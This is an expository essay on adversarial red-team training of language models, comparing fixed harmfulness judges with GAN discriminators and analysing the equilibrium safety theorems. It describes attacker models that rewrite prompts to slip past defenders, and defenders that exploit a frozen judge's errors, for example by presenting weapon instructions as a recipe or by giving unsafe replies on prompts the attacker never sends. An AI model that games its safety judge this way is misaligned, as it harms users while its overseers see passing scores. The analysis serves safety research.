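# Fixed harmfulness judges and learned discriminators in adversarial training of language models

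## Who learns and who scores in the two kinds of training

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before others do. Attacks on large language models are mostly prompts that draw out harmful answers. People first wrote these prompts by hand. Researchers now also train one language model to write them and, in more recent work, train a second model against the first. The *attacker* learns to write prompts on which the other model fails. The *defender*, which the developer intends to release, learns to answer safely and usefully. Training both requires a measure of which model did better, so a third component, the *scorer*, assigns each exchange a number called the reward. The scorer is usually a *frozen judge*, a model whose parameters stay fixed while the attacker and defender train.

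An older method, the generative adversarial network (GAN), also trains two neural networks against each other, and much of the theory of adversarial training comes from it. In a GAN, one network generates outputs and the other scores them, without a separate judge. The scoring network, called the *learned discriminator*, keeps learning throughout training.

### One step of a GAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed GANs as a way to train a network that produces new samples resembling a given data set, for instance images of handwritten digits. The generator, G, turns random noise z into a sample G(z). The discriminator, D, takes a sample x and outputs the probability D(x) that x came from the data set and not from G. Both networks train on one quantity:

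V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real examples and the second is over generated ones. Training updates D to raise V and G to lower it.

Each training step updates the discriminator, D, first. The generator, G, turns a batch of noise into samples, the training program draws equally many real examples, and the update raises D's output on the real examples and lowers it on the generated ones. Nobody has to label the examples, because the program drew one set from the data and the other from the generator. To update G, the program runs fresh noise through G and then D, and works backwards from D's output to find how each parameter of G should change to raise that output. Goodfellow and colleagues allow several discriminator updates for each generator update, but they used one in their experiments.

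Suppose D assigns 0.9 to a real digit and 0.2 to a generated one. The pair contributes log 0.9 + log 0.8 to V, about −0.33. If D could not tell them apart and assigned 0.5 to each, the contribution would be about −1.39. Early in training, the generated digits are so poor that D scores them near zero, where log(1 − D) is nearly flat, so G gets little training signal. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. At D = 0.01, the slope of this function with respect to D's raw output, before conversion to a probability, is 0.99, while the original's slope has magnitude 0.01.

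The discriminator D gives the generator G a score for its samples and a direction for improving them. When G finds a weakness in D, samples that exploit it appear in D's next training batch, correctly labeled as generated, so D can learn from them. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that D's updates must keep up with G's, because G can map many different noise inputs to the same output if it trains too long without an update to D.

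### One step of red-team training

A language model writes by drawing tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time, according to their probabilities. A judge scores the finished text, but training can't follow a gradient from that score back through the drawn tokens to show how the model should change. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning. The model writes many texts, the judge scores them, and the update makes the better-than-average texts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

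Without a constraint, this procedure will drift towards any text that scores well, whether or not it is readable. Most systems therefore add a *KL penalty*, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before training. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, point out that the penalty also makes the search easier, because it confines training to human-readable text, a comparatively small part of all possible text.

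Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe an early one-sided version in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They trained an attacker in this way against a fixed chatbot of 280 billion parameters and used a fixed classifier of offensive language as the scorer. With the weakest KL penalty they tried, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

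*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a training loop in which both the attacker and the defender learn. The loop starts from a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites a harmful seed to make it stealthier, or a harmless seed to make it look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The defender sees only the rewrite and replies. WildGuard-7B, a frozen safety classifier, then acts as the judge and gives yes-or-no labels for whether the rewrite is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

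The labels determine the rewards. The defender is rewarded if its reply is harmless and penalized if it is harmful. It is also rewarded for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and penalized for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's rewards. A *faithfulness check* also rewards the attacker when the judge puts the rewrite in the same class as the seed, and penalizes it otherwise. The harmless seeds are meant to prevent over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), because without them a defender could score well by refusing everything.

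One of the harmless seeds that Liu and colleagues quote asks for a program that reads public government files. The attacker might rewrite it as "Write a script that goes through a government server and pulls every file the public portal exposes." If we use illustrative rewards of 1 for harmfulness, 1 for refusal and 0.5 for faithfulness, and leave out a further reward for correct formatting, the outcome depends on the reply and on how the judge labels the rewrite.

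| Defender's reply | Judge's label for the rewrite | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working script | Harmless (correct) | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5 |
| Refusal | Harmless (correct) | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Working script | Harmful (wrong) | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 + 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Refusal | Harmful (wrong) | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5 |

The defender scores highest by writing the script if the label is correct, but by refusing the harmless request if the label is wrong, so a single error by the judge reverses which response training favors. The attacker can also benefit from the error. With these reward sizes, it loses 1.5 points against a defender that writes the script when the judge is right, but only 0.5 when the judge is wrong. A uselessly vague script would also get the full 2 points in the first row, since none of the three labels measures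 quality. Liu and colleagues report that training on the game reward alone can degrade the model's general conversation, so they mix in ordinary supervised examples.

Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the penalty is 0.05 for a reply that the defender is now about 150 times as likely to produce as the reference model (a log ratio of 5). This leaves the working script in the first row with a reward of 1.95. If the defender's rewards in that batch average 1.15 after the penalty, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the script's normalised score is (1.95 − 1.15) / 0.8 = 1, and the update makes such replies more likely. A refusal with the same KL penalty would score −1.5 and become less likely. The program updates the attacker in the same way, using the attacker's own average. The step doesn't change WildGuard-7B's parameters, so if it mislabels this rewrite now, it will mislabel it again in the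 next round.

In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender, so both updates change the same parameters. Paulus and colleagues keep two separate models in their system, AdvGame, because they argue that a model able to write harmful attacks cannot be a safe defender. They also use a *pairwise judge*, which picks the better of two responses instead of scoring a single response. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, which also keeps two models and updates them alternately.

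### Zero-sum games and Nash equilibrium

A game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In the simplest form of a GAN, according to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the two networks' losses always add up to zero. They no longer do once the generator switches to maximising log D. In Self-RedTeam, the harmfulness and refusal rewards also cancel, but only the attacker receives the faithfulness reward, so the first row of the example adds up to 0.5.

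Researchers disagree about whether red-team training should be zero-sum. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), an external judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 and the two sides receive complementary rewards. The argument for this design is that the two objectives cannot both improve at once, which stabilises training. Paulus and colleagues object that a zero-sum attacker can win too easily by making the defender produce gibberish. Self-RedTeam's scoring partly supports this objection. If the judge labels a garbled reply to a harmful prompt as neither harmful nor a refusal, the attacker scores 0 before the faithfulness term, 2 points more than it would for a clean refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker gets no particular reward for gibberish.

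A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. It need not be a good outcome. Suppose every seed is harmful and every rewrite must remain harmful. A defender that refuses everything then collects 2 points each time, no rewrite can change that, and no other way of replying would earn more. This is an equilibrium, but the model is useless. In both kinds of training, the scorer determines what counts as a gain. For the GAN, Goodfellow and colleagues prove under idealised conditions that at equilibrium the generator's distribution exactly matches that of the data. In red-team training, an equilibrium means only that neither player can improve its reward alone, and that reward is based on the judge's verdicts.

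### Where the labels come from

Some red-team systems do train the scorer. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator in turn, keeping the other two fixed while one updates. The evaluator learns to sort replies into unsafe ones, bare refusals, and safe and helpful answers. Its task still differs from that of a GAN discriminator, which learns only to tell the generator's current output from real examples.

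| Method | Who generates | Who scores | Who learns | Source of the truth labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, Goodfellow and colleagues | Generator | Discriminator | Generator and discriminator | The program knows which samples are real data |
| Perez and colleagues | Attacker; a fixed chatbot replies | Fixed offensiveness classifier | Attacker | A dialogue data set on which the classifier trained beforehand |
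| Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues | One model in both roles | WildGuard-7B | That one model | Data set for the seed's class; the judge's own labels for rewrite and reply |
| AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues | Attacker and defender | Pairwise judge (Qwen2.5-32B or Llama3.3-70B-Abliterated) | Attacker and defender | Data set for the seed's class; the judge's own preferences for the rest |
| AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Attacker and defender | GPT-4.1 with written rubrics | Attacker and defender, in alternation | Data set for the seed's class; the judge's own scores for the rest |
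| TriPlay-RL, Tan and colleagues | Attacker and defender | Evaluator | Attacker, defender and evaluator, in turn | Majority vote of a panel of other models |

The last column matters as much as the one before it. A GAN has true labels at every step because the program records where each sample came from. Whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgement, and in every red-team system in the table, a model makes that judgement. Even the evaluator in TriPlay-RL gets its labels from models other than the three that the loop trains.

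### The comparison in AdvGRPO

In AdvGRPO, the attacker earns a reward 𝒜, which measures how far the defender's reply fulfils a harmful request, and the defender earns 1 − 𝒜. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the two as "coupled via 𝒜 with opposing signs" and call this analogous to the dynamic between generator and discriminator in a GAN.

In both kinds of training, two networks are trained to push the same quantity in opposite directions, each against an opponent that keeps changing. The updates also alternate in a similar way, with one network frozen while the other trains.

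But the defender in AdvGRPO is a poor analogue of a discriminator, because it learns but does not score. A discriminator does both, and the generator learns from its score, D(G(z)), and from the gradient of that score. The defender outputs text, and no gradient passes through it to the attacker. The score 𝒜 comes from GPT-4.1, which reads the defender's reply and is never updated during training.

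The attacker's and defender's rewards are also only partly coupled. The attacker has a second reward, for the quality of its prompts, that isn't part of the defender's reward. On harmless requests, the defender answers the plain request and earns a separate helpfulness score, with no attacker involved. The loop also has no equivalent of the real data that a GAN discriminator compares with generated samples, since GPT-4.1 judges by a rubric instead.

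A closer analogy to a GAN would treat the judge as the discriminator and the defender as a generator, since the defender writes the text that the judge grades. But a GAN depends on training its discriminator, and this judge never trains. Training it would require new labels for each round's replies, and those labels would have to be correct in the cases the judge gets wrong.

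## What convergence proofs for GANs assume

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a GAN's generator can match its data, but their proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change in the generator. Later proofs drop that assumption, but most apply only when training starts close to the solution. All these proofs assume that the discriminator keeps learning.

### The optimal discriminator

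Take a fixed generator, and let p_data(x) and p_g(x) be the probabilities of a sample x in the data and under the generator. The value function V is then the sum, over all possible x, of

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

with an integral in place of the sum if x is continuous. A discriminator with unlimited capacity can take any value at any x, so maximising V means maximising each term separately. The slope of a log y + b log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which reaches zero at y = a/(a + b). The best discriminator against this generator is therefore

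D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

This equals 1/2 wherever the generator produces x exactly as often as it occurs in the data. It is higher where the generator produces x too rarely and lower where it produces x too often.

Substituting D* into V gives C(G), the generator's objective against a perfect discriminator. Let m be the average of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. Each denominator in D* and 1 − D* equals 2m, and taking the 2 out of each logarithm leaves

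C(G) = −log 4 + KL(p_data‖m) + KL(p_g‖m) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data‖p_g)

Here KL(p‖m) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/m) over samples from p. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean of the two KL terms, which is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The minimum of C(G) is therefore −log 4, about −1.39, and a generator reaches it only if its distribution exactly matches the data distribution.

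That result locates the optimum, and a separate proposition gives conditions under which training reaches it. Goodfellow and colleagues assume that both networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum at each step, and that each update changes p_g itself so as to improve C. Under these assumptions, p_g converges to p_data. In the proof, V is linear in p_g for any fixed D, because p_g enters only as the weights of an average. C is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex and has no false minimum where the generator could get stuck. The slope of V at the current D* is also a valid slope of C, so small steps against an up-to-date discriminator lead to the one minimum.

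Real GANs don't meet these conditions. Training adjusts a network's parameters, not the distribution p_g directly, and V is generally not convex in those parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that a multilayer network introduces multiple critical points, and they rely on good performance in practice rather than a proof. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* states outright that the convergence results do not apply to deep networks updated in parameter space, because they depend on convexity.

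### A two-outcome example with a moving and a frozen discriminator

Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin, and the generator produces heads with probability 0.9 and tails with probability 0.1. The optimal discriminator assigns 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36 to heads and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83 to tails. The generator is trained to lower V, and it can do so by producing more tails, which score higher. The table shows what happens as the generator moves probability from heads to tails. The second column gives the optimal discriminator at each point, and the last column gives V if the discriminator stays frozen at its initial values.

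| Generator (heads, tails) | Optimal D for this generator | JSD from the data | V with D frozen at (0.36, 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.36, 0.83 | 0.102 | −1.18 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.42, 0.63 | 0.021 | −1.45 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | −1.72 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.63, 0.42 | 0.021 | −1.99 |
| 0, 1 | 1.00, 0.33 | 0.216 | −2.40 |

If the discriminator keeps adapting to the generator's current output, the advantage of tails shrinks as the generator produces more of them and disappears when their probability reaches 0.5. Above 0.5, heads score higher, so training pushes the probability of tails back down.

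If the discriminator is frozen, each 0.1 of probability that the generator moves from heads to tails lowers V by 0.135, however much it has already moved. The generator therefore moves past the correct distribution and stops only when it produces nothing but tails. By then, its JSD from the data is about twice what it was at the start, even though every step improved its score.

The same thing happens with any frozen discriminator that scores one outcome as more likely to be real than the other, because V is linear in p_g and a linear function takes its minimum at an extreme. Freezing the discriminator at its equilibrium value of 0.5 for both outcomes doesn't help either. V is then −log 4 for every generator, so minimizing it does not keep the generator at the data distribution.

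Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) ran a similar test on real networks in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*. They trained three standard kinds of GAN on two image sets, handwritten digits and celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator updates each, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for another 10,000. In all six cases the generator's pictures lost their quality completely while its objective improved rapidly from the start, so the trained pairs were not Nash equilibria.

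### Local guarantees for networks

In practice, neither network reaches its optimum before the other moves. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, therefore study whether a GAN that starts close to an equilibrium returns to it when both networks take small gradient steps at the same time. This depends on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small displacement of the parameters changes the next updates. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, displacements shrink exponentially. If any has a positive real part, some displacements grow. Purely imaginary eigenvalues don't determine whether the parameters return to the equilibrium, and the parameters may circle it.

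General theory offers little help here. Gradient methods converge in games that are convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that a GAN can fail this test even when both networks are linear. The objective can be concave in the generator's parameters, and the generator is the player trying to minimise it. Their theorem therefore needs conditions of its own at the equilibrium:

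- The generator reproduces the data exactly, and the discriminator's raw output is zero (a probability of 1/2) on all of it.
- The function f that turns raw outputs into the objective has a non-zero slope at zero and curves downward there. The original GAN's f does.
- Any small change to the discriminator's parameters either moves its outputs away from zero, with non-zero curvature, or leaves the equilibrium intact. A similar condition holds for the generator, so the discriminator can detect every small departure from the data.
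- All nearby generators have the same support as the data, meaning that they can produce exactly the same set of samples.

Nagarajan and Kolter also give an alternative to the first condition for a generator that can't match the data. It requires a discriminator that is linear in its parameters and still outputs zero on both real and generated samples.

The stability comes from the discriminator's updates, which provide all the damping. In the Jacobian, the block for the discriminator's effect on itself is negative, so it damps displacements. Two other blocks describe each network's effect on the other. The block for the generator's effect on itself is zero, because all generators score the same against a discriminator that outputs zero everywhere. Nagarajan and Kolter note that the generator is therefore not stable "independently", although the two networks together are. Freezing the discriminator,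 as red-team training freezes its judge, would remove all the damping.

The Wasserstein GAN uses the difference between the discriminator's average outputs on real and generated samples, without logarithms. Its f is linear, so it has no curvature and the damping block is zero. Nagarajan and Kolter show that training can then circle the equilibrium forever. They restore stability by adding a penalty to the generator's update, based on how strongly the discriminator would respond. They note that their analysis covers only what happens near an equilibrium and does not show that one exists.

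*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) gives a different proof, in which each network has its own learning rate. The discriminator learns faster, so it stays near its optimum while the generator changes slowly. This comes closer to the original assumption of an optimal discriminator without training the discriminator to completion before each generator update. The generator's rate a(n) and the discriminator's rate b(n) must both shrink over time, but slowly enough that the total distance training can cover is unlimited, and a(n)/b(n) must tend to zero. For example, a(n) = 1/n and b(n) = 1/n^0.6 would qualify. After 100,000 updates, the generator's rate would be 1% of the discriminator's.

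The proof also requires that, for each fixed generator, the discriminator converges to a local optimum, and that this optimum moves smoothly as the generator changes. The generator must also converge when the discriminator stays at that moving optimum. The gradients must change smoothly too, which rules out networks with ReLU units, a common component whose slope jumps at zero. If all these conditions hold and the parameters stay bounded, training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can gain by making a small change alone. With equal learning rates, Heusel and colleagues can show only that training keeps returning to a possibly very large neighbourhood of the solution. In their experiments, they look for a pair of learning rates at which the generator disturbs the discriminator little enough for the discriminator to converge.

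### The Dirac-GAN

The condition on supports is harder to meet than it looks. Realistic photographs probably occupy a thin slice of all possible arrangements of pixels, and the outputs of a slightly wrong generator occupy a slightly different slice. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the JSD saturates when these supports do not overlap. It then equals log 2 however far apart they are, so C(G) does not show whether the generator is getting closer.

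Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduce this situation to two numbers in a model they call the Dirac-GAN. Every data point is 0. The generator always outputs a single number θ, its only parameter. The discriminator is a line through the origin, D(x) = ψx, with slope ψ as its only parameter. In their sign convention, a high output marks a sample as generated. The objective is

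L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

The generator lowers L and the discriminator raises it. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every input the same score.

Suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. The discriminator tilts upward, which pushes θ down towards the data. But ψ keeps growing as long as θ is positive, so the slope is steepest just as θ reaches 0, and it pushes θ below 0. The discriminator then tilts back, and the cycle repeats. With infinitely small steps, the generator changes at the rate −f′(ψθ)ψ and the discriminator at f′(ψθ)θ. θ² + ψ² therefore stays constant, so the pair moves in a circle around the equilibrium and never gets closer.

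Finite steps can make this worse. When both networks update at once, each step moves the pair further from the equilibrium, whatever the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, a pair that starts 0.01 from the equilibrium is about 0.035 away after 1,000 steps. In Mescheder and colleagues' simulations, updating the networks in turn produced stable cycles, with no sign of convergence. Freezing the discriminator does not help either, because θ then moves in one direction forever if the discriminator's slope is non-zero and never moves if the slope is zero.

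The counterexample violates a condition of each earlier theorem, so it does not contradict them. A generator at θ = 0.01 has a different support from data at 0, which violates Nagarajan and Kolter's last condition. Heusel and colleagues' theorem requires an optimal discriminator for every generator, but here none exists unless θ is 0, because a steeper slope always does better. Mescheder and colleagues tried separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator on the Dirac-GAN and found that they did not help.

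What does help is a penalty on the discriminator's slope. Mescheder and colleagues subtract (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective, where γ sets the strength. The eigenvalues change from ±f′(0)i to

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

For any positive γ, both eigenvalues have negative real parts and training converges locally. Since f′(0) is 1/2 here, a γ of 0.2 turns the circle into an inward spiral. At the same learning rate of 0.1, the run that starts at distance 0.01 now ends at a distance below 0.00001 after 1,000 steps. At γ = 1, the rotation disappears. The penalty works because it flattens the discriminator once the generator has reached the data, so the discriminator no longer pushes the generator away.

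For GANs in general, the corresponding penalty is the average squared gradient of the discriminator with respect to its input, taken over real samples (R1) or generated ones (R2). Mescheder and colleagues prove that with either penalty, training converges if it starts near the equilibrium, even when the real and generated distributions have different supports. The theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution and that the discriminator can detect any departure from it. In their experiments, R1 also kept training stable on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, while training without it quickly collapsed to a narrow range of outputs.

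A method that fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN can still be useful. WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein variant that pushes the length of the discriminator's gradient towards 1 instead of 0, does not converge there, but Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that others have used it successfully on images and leave the explanation open.

### GANs without a Nash equilibrium

If the generator can reproduce the data, the GAN game always has a Nash equilibrium in which the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every sample the same score. Farnia and Ozdaglar consider this case of little interest, because a generator that exactly matches a finite training set has only memorised it. Many successful GANs also limit the generator in ways that prevent an exact match.

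For such generators, they prove that an equilibrium may not exist. In their main example, the data follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation σ is greater than 1. The generator is linear, and a limit on its weights keeps the standard deviation of its output at 1 or below. The original GAN then has no Nash equilibrium, and neither do two Wasserstein versions under similar conditions.

A one-dimensional case with σ = 2 shows why. The generator comes closest to the data when its distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then produces too many samples near the centre and too few far out, so the optimal discriminator outputs 0.33 at x = 0, 0.69 at x = 2 and 0.94 at x = 3. If the discriminator were fixed, the generator would gain by shifting its whole distribution sideways towards higher scores. That shift would take it further from the data, and a discriminator that could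 respond would then give those samples lower scores. Therefore, no pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

Farnia and Ozdaglar show that the two Wasserstein versions can have an equilibrium even with an imperfect generator. This happens when the data's spread σ is below 1 and the generator's spread cannot go below 1. The fixed discriminator then favors the centre, and the generator already concentrates its samples there as tightly as it can.

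Because many GANs train well without a Nash equilibrium, Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker concept, the *proximal equilibrium*. Before a change in the generator counts as a gain, the discriminator may respond, at a cost that grows with the size of its move:

V_prox(G, D) = max over D̃ of [V(G, D̃) − (λ/2)‖D̃ − D‖²]

When λ is very large, the discriminator stays fixed and the equilibrium is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0, the discriminator can respond fully, so the generator moves first. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) notes that such a game has an equilibrium under mild continuity assumptions.

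Farnia and Ozdaglar then repeated their test on trained GANs with λ = 0.1, giving the discriminator 50 optimisation steps to respond before each generator update. In the GAN they report in most detail, the objective hardly changed and image quality did not decline. The trained generator's stability thus depended on the discriminator's ability to respond to its updates. Training with the proximal objective from the start also raised the Inception score, a measure of image quality and variety, in all four configurations they compared, by 0.4 to 0.6 points in three and 1.7 in the fourth.

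### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory has produced more stable training methods and a global convergence guarantee for a limited class of networks, but the proofs still do not cover the deep networks that people train.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, study a loss in which the discriminator scores each generated sample relative to a real one. They prove that training on this loss alone does not always converge, and that adding either the R1 or the R2 penalty makes it converge locally. They tested the loss on images that each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. With R1 alone, training diverged early, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not prevent this. With both penalties, training was stable and the generator produced all 1,000 combinations, compared with 693 for the original GAN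 loss with the same penalties.

The method in the failed run had a local convergence proof and still diverged. The proof assumes that training starts near the equilibrium, which Huang and colleagues explain is very unlikely with a new generator. Early in training, R1 restrains the discriminator only on real samples, so the discriminator's gradients on generated samples can explode. The stable loss also let Huang and colleagues remove many of the ad hoc tricks that GANs had accumulated. On a standard set of face images, their simpler network scored 2.75 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, against 3.78 for the earlier StyleGAN2.

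Some newer proofs put the damping elsewhere or restrict the networks. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds a penalty that pulls the generator towards a running average of its own past parameters, and shows that this is enough to make the Dirac-GAN converge locally, though the discriminator still has to learn. *Dictionary-Transform Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) makes the generator and discriminator both linear maps, and shows that alternating training comes within a distance of the equilibrium that shrinks like 1/√N for N training samples.

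The largest theoretical step is *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* by Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), which gives conditions under which alternating gradient updates reach a Nash equilibrium without starting near it. To their knowledge, this is the first such result for games involving two-layer neural networks. The game must have *hidden convexity*, meaning that it has an underlying convex-concave structure even though it is not convex-concave in the networks' parameters. The networks must also be very wide and have suitable starting values. With enough width, the game very probably satisfies a condition that rules out points where a player's gradient is zero but the player could still do better.

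The theorem covers zero-sum games between networks in general, but an ordinary GAN does not automatically meet its conditions. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof uses convexity in the generator's distribution, but a generator network outputs individual samples, and the discriminator's score need not be convex in those samples.

The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the classical conditions for global convergence still fail for deep GANs, where both players are neural networks, and that training can cycle or collapse. More exact results about the ideal discriminator may not settle whether training converges. *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (2026) proves that an optimal discriminator with a limit on its steepness approaches the unlimited one as the limit rises, but it leaves to a separate analysis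 whether raising the limit gradually during training would help a GAN converge.

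## What an equilibrium guarantees when the judge is fixed

A frozen judge applies the same scoring rule throughout training, so theorists can treat its scores as the payoffs of a fixed game between attacker and defender. Liu and colleagues use this approach to prove that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely. Paulus and colleagues derive a formula for the equilibrium replies. Both results take the judge's scores as given, and theorists can use the formula to calculate how much harm a small error in those scores can do.

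### The safety theorem for Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues prove their theorem for a simplified version of the Self-RedTeam game. The attacker draws a prompt x from its strategy π_A. The defender draws a reply y from its own strategy π_D, which depends on x. The judge then gives the pair a score r(x, y) between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores exactly −1, while a safe one scores 0 or more, depending on its quality. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it, which makes the game zero-sum:

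min over π_A, max over π_D of E[r(x, y)]

According to Theorem 1, at any Nash equilibrium the defender's reply to every prompt scores at least 0 and is therefore safe. This holds even for prompts that the attacker never sends at that equilibrium.

The proof works by contradiction. It assumes that a plain refusal scores zero, as a safe reply of low quality.

1. Suppose that the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt x₀, and so scores −1 there.
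2. An attacker that always sent x₀ would hold the defender to an average of −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well as that, or it would gain by switching. The defender's average at equilibrium is therefore −1 or less.
3. A defender that refused everything would average at least 0 against any attacker. The equilibrium defender would gain by switching to refusals, so the pair was not an equilibrium after all.

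Liu and colleagues defend the assumption about refusals by pointing out that the reward models used in ordinary safety training rate helpfulness as well as harmlessness. They also use the theorem to argue for training both players together, since training against a fixed opponent cannot reach an equilibrium. The theorem does not require the judge to be trained with them, because the judge's scores define the game.

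### The limits that Liu and colleagues give

Liu and colleagues explain in an appendix that their theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will converge to one. The formatting and faithfulness rewards are not zero-sum, so they treat these rewards as limits on the strategies each player may use. Both players must follow the format. The attacker must also remain able to produce harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. The guarantee therefore covers only attackers that stay within these limits.

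In practice, training penalises violations of these limits instead of enforcing them. Liu and colleagues argue that the resulting error is bounded if the penalties are large enough.

They also write that the theorem applies to the restricted game "verbatim", but the restrictions exclude both strategies that the proof relies on. A defender that refuses everything also refuses harmless requests, and an attacker that always sends a harmful x₀ cannot produce harmless prompts. A modified proof can avoid this problem by having the attacker send x₀ only when its seed is harmful and the defender refuse only prompts that come from harmful seeds. This works if the defender can tell from the prompt alone whether its seed was harmful, a condition that is also a problem for AdvGame.

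A more basic limit is that "safe" means safe according to the judge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this when they introduce the theorem, but they also describe the theoretical endpoint of their training as "a fully secure LLM", which would require a judge that makes no errors. If WildGuard-7B misclassified instructions for making a weapon as harmless whenever a reply presented them as a cooking recipe, a defender that answered in this style would still satisfy the theorem.

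Because the game is zero-sum, the attacker would not be rewarded for exposing the judge's errors. Training steers it away from prompts on which the judge approves harmful replies.

### A defender that answers at random

The proof also assumes that the defender's reply to x₀ is always unsafe. Language models sample their replies at random, so the same prompt can get a safe reply one time and an unsafe reply the next. For such a defender, the proof shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual replies can then be unsafe as long as better ones offset them on average. The following game, which does not appear in either paper, shows how often this can happen.

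The attacker can send one of two prompts. The judge scores the replies as follows.

| | Refusal | Safe and helpful reply | Unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0 | None exists | −1 |
| Prompt B | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose the attacker always sends A and the defender always refuses it. If the defender received B, it would answer safely 70% of the time and unsafely 30%, for an average score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

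The attacker can't gain by sending B, because that would raise the defender's average score from 0 to 0.4. The defender can't gain either, because a refusal is already its best reply to A, and changing its replies to B would not affect its score when the attacker never sends B. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the defender in it would give unsafe replies to B 30% of the time.

If the defender is unsafe on B with probability p, its average payoff there is 1 − 2p. The pair remains an equilibrium as long as this average is at least 0, so p can be as high as one half.

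The exact limit on the unsafe share depends on the value of the game, which is the defender's average score at equilibrium. The defender must average at least this much on every prompt, because otherwise the attacker would switch to a prompt where the defender scored less. With scores of +1 and −1 and a game value of v, the unsafe share can therefore reach (1 − v)/2. Here v is 0, because the defender's best reply to A is a refusal, which scores 0. If the defender could earn +1 on every prompt, v would be 1 and the equilibrium would rule out unsafe replies. If a refusal of A scored −0.5, the unsafe share on B could reach 75%.

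The reward for quality creates this leeway. If no safe reply scored above 0, nothing could offset the −1 for an unsafe one, and an average of zero would require every reply to be safe. The leeway exists only on prompts that the attacker doesn't send. On prompts that the attacker does send, the defender must maximise its score, so it can mix replies only if they all share the highest score.

A standard safety test could miss a defender like this. Liu and colleagues sample replies at temperature 1 during training, which follows the model's own probabilities, but test safety at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. An unsafe reply that appears in 30% of samples at temperature 1 might never appear at temperature 0.

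### What subgame perfection adds

A stronger concept, the *subgame perfect equilibrium*, requires the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, whether or not the attacker ever sends it. Wen and colleagues use this concept for MAGIC, a training system with separate attacker and defender models. They assume that every prompt has a fallback reply, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0. They prove that in such an equilibrium, every reply the defender could give to any prompt also scores at least 0.

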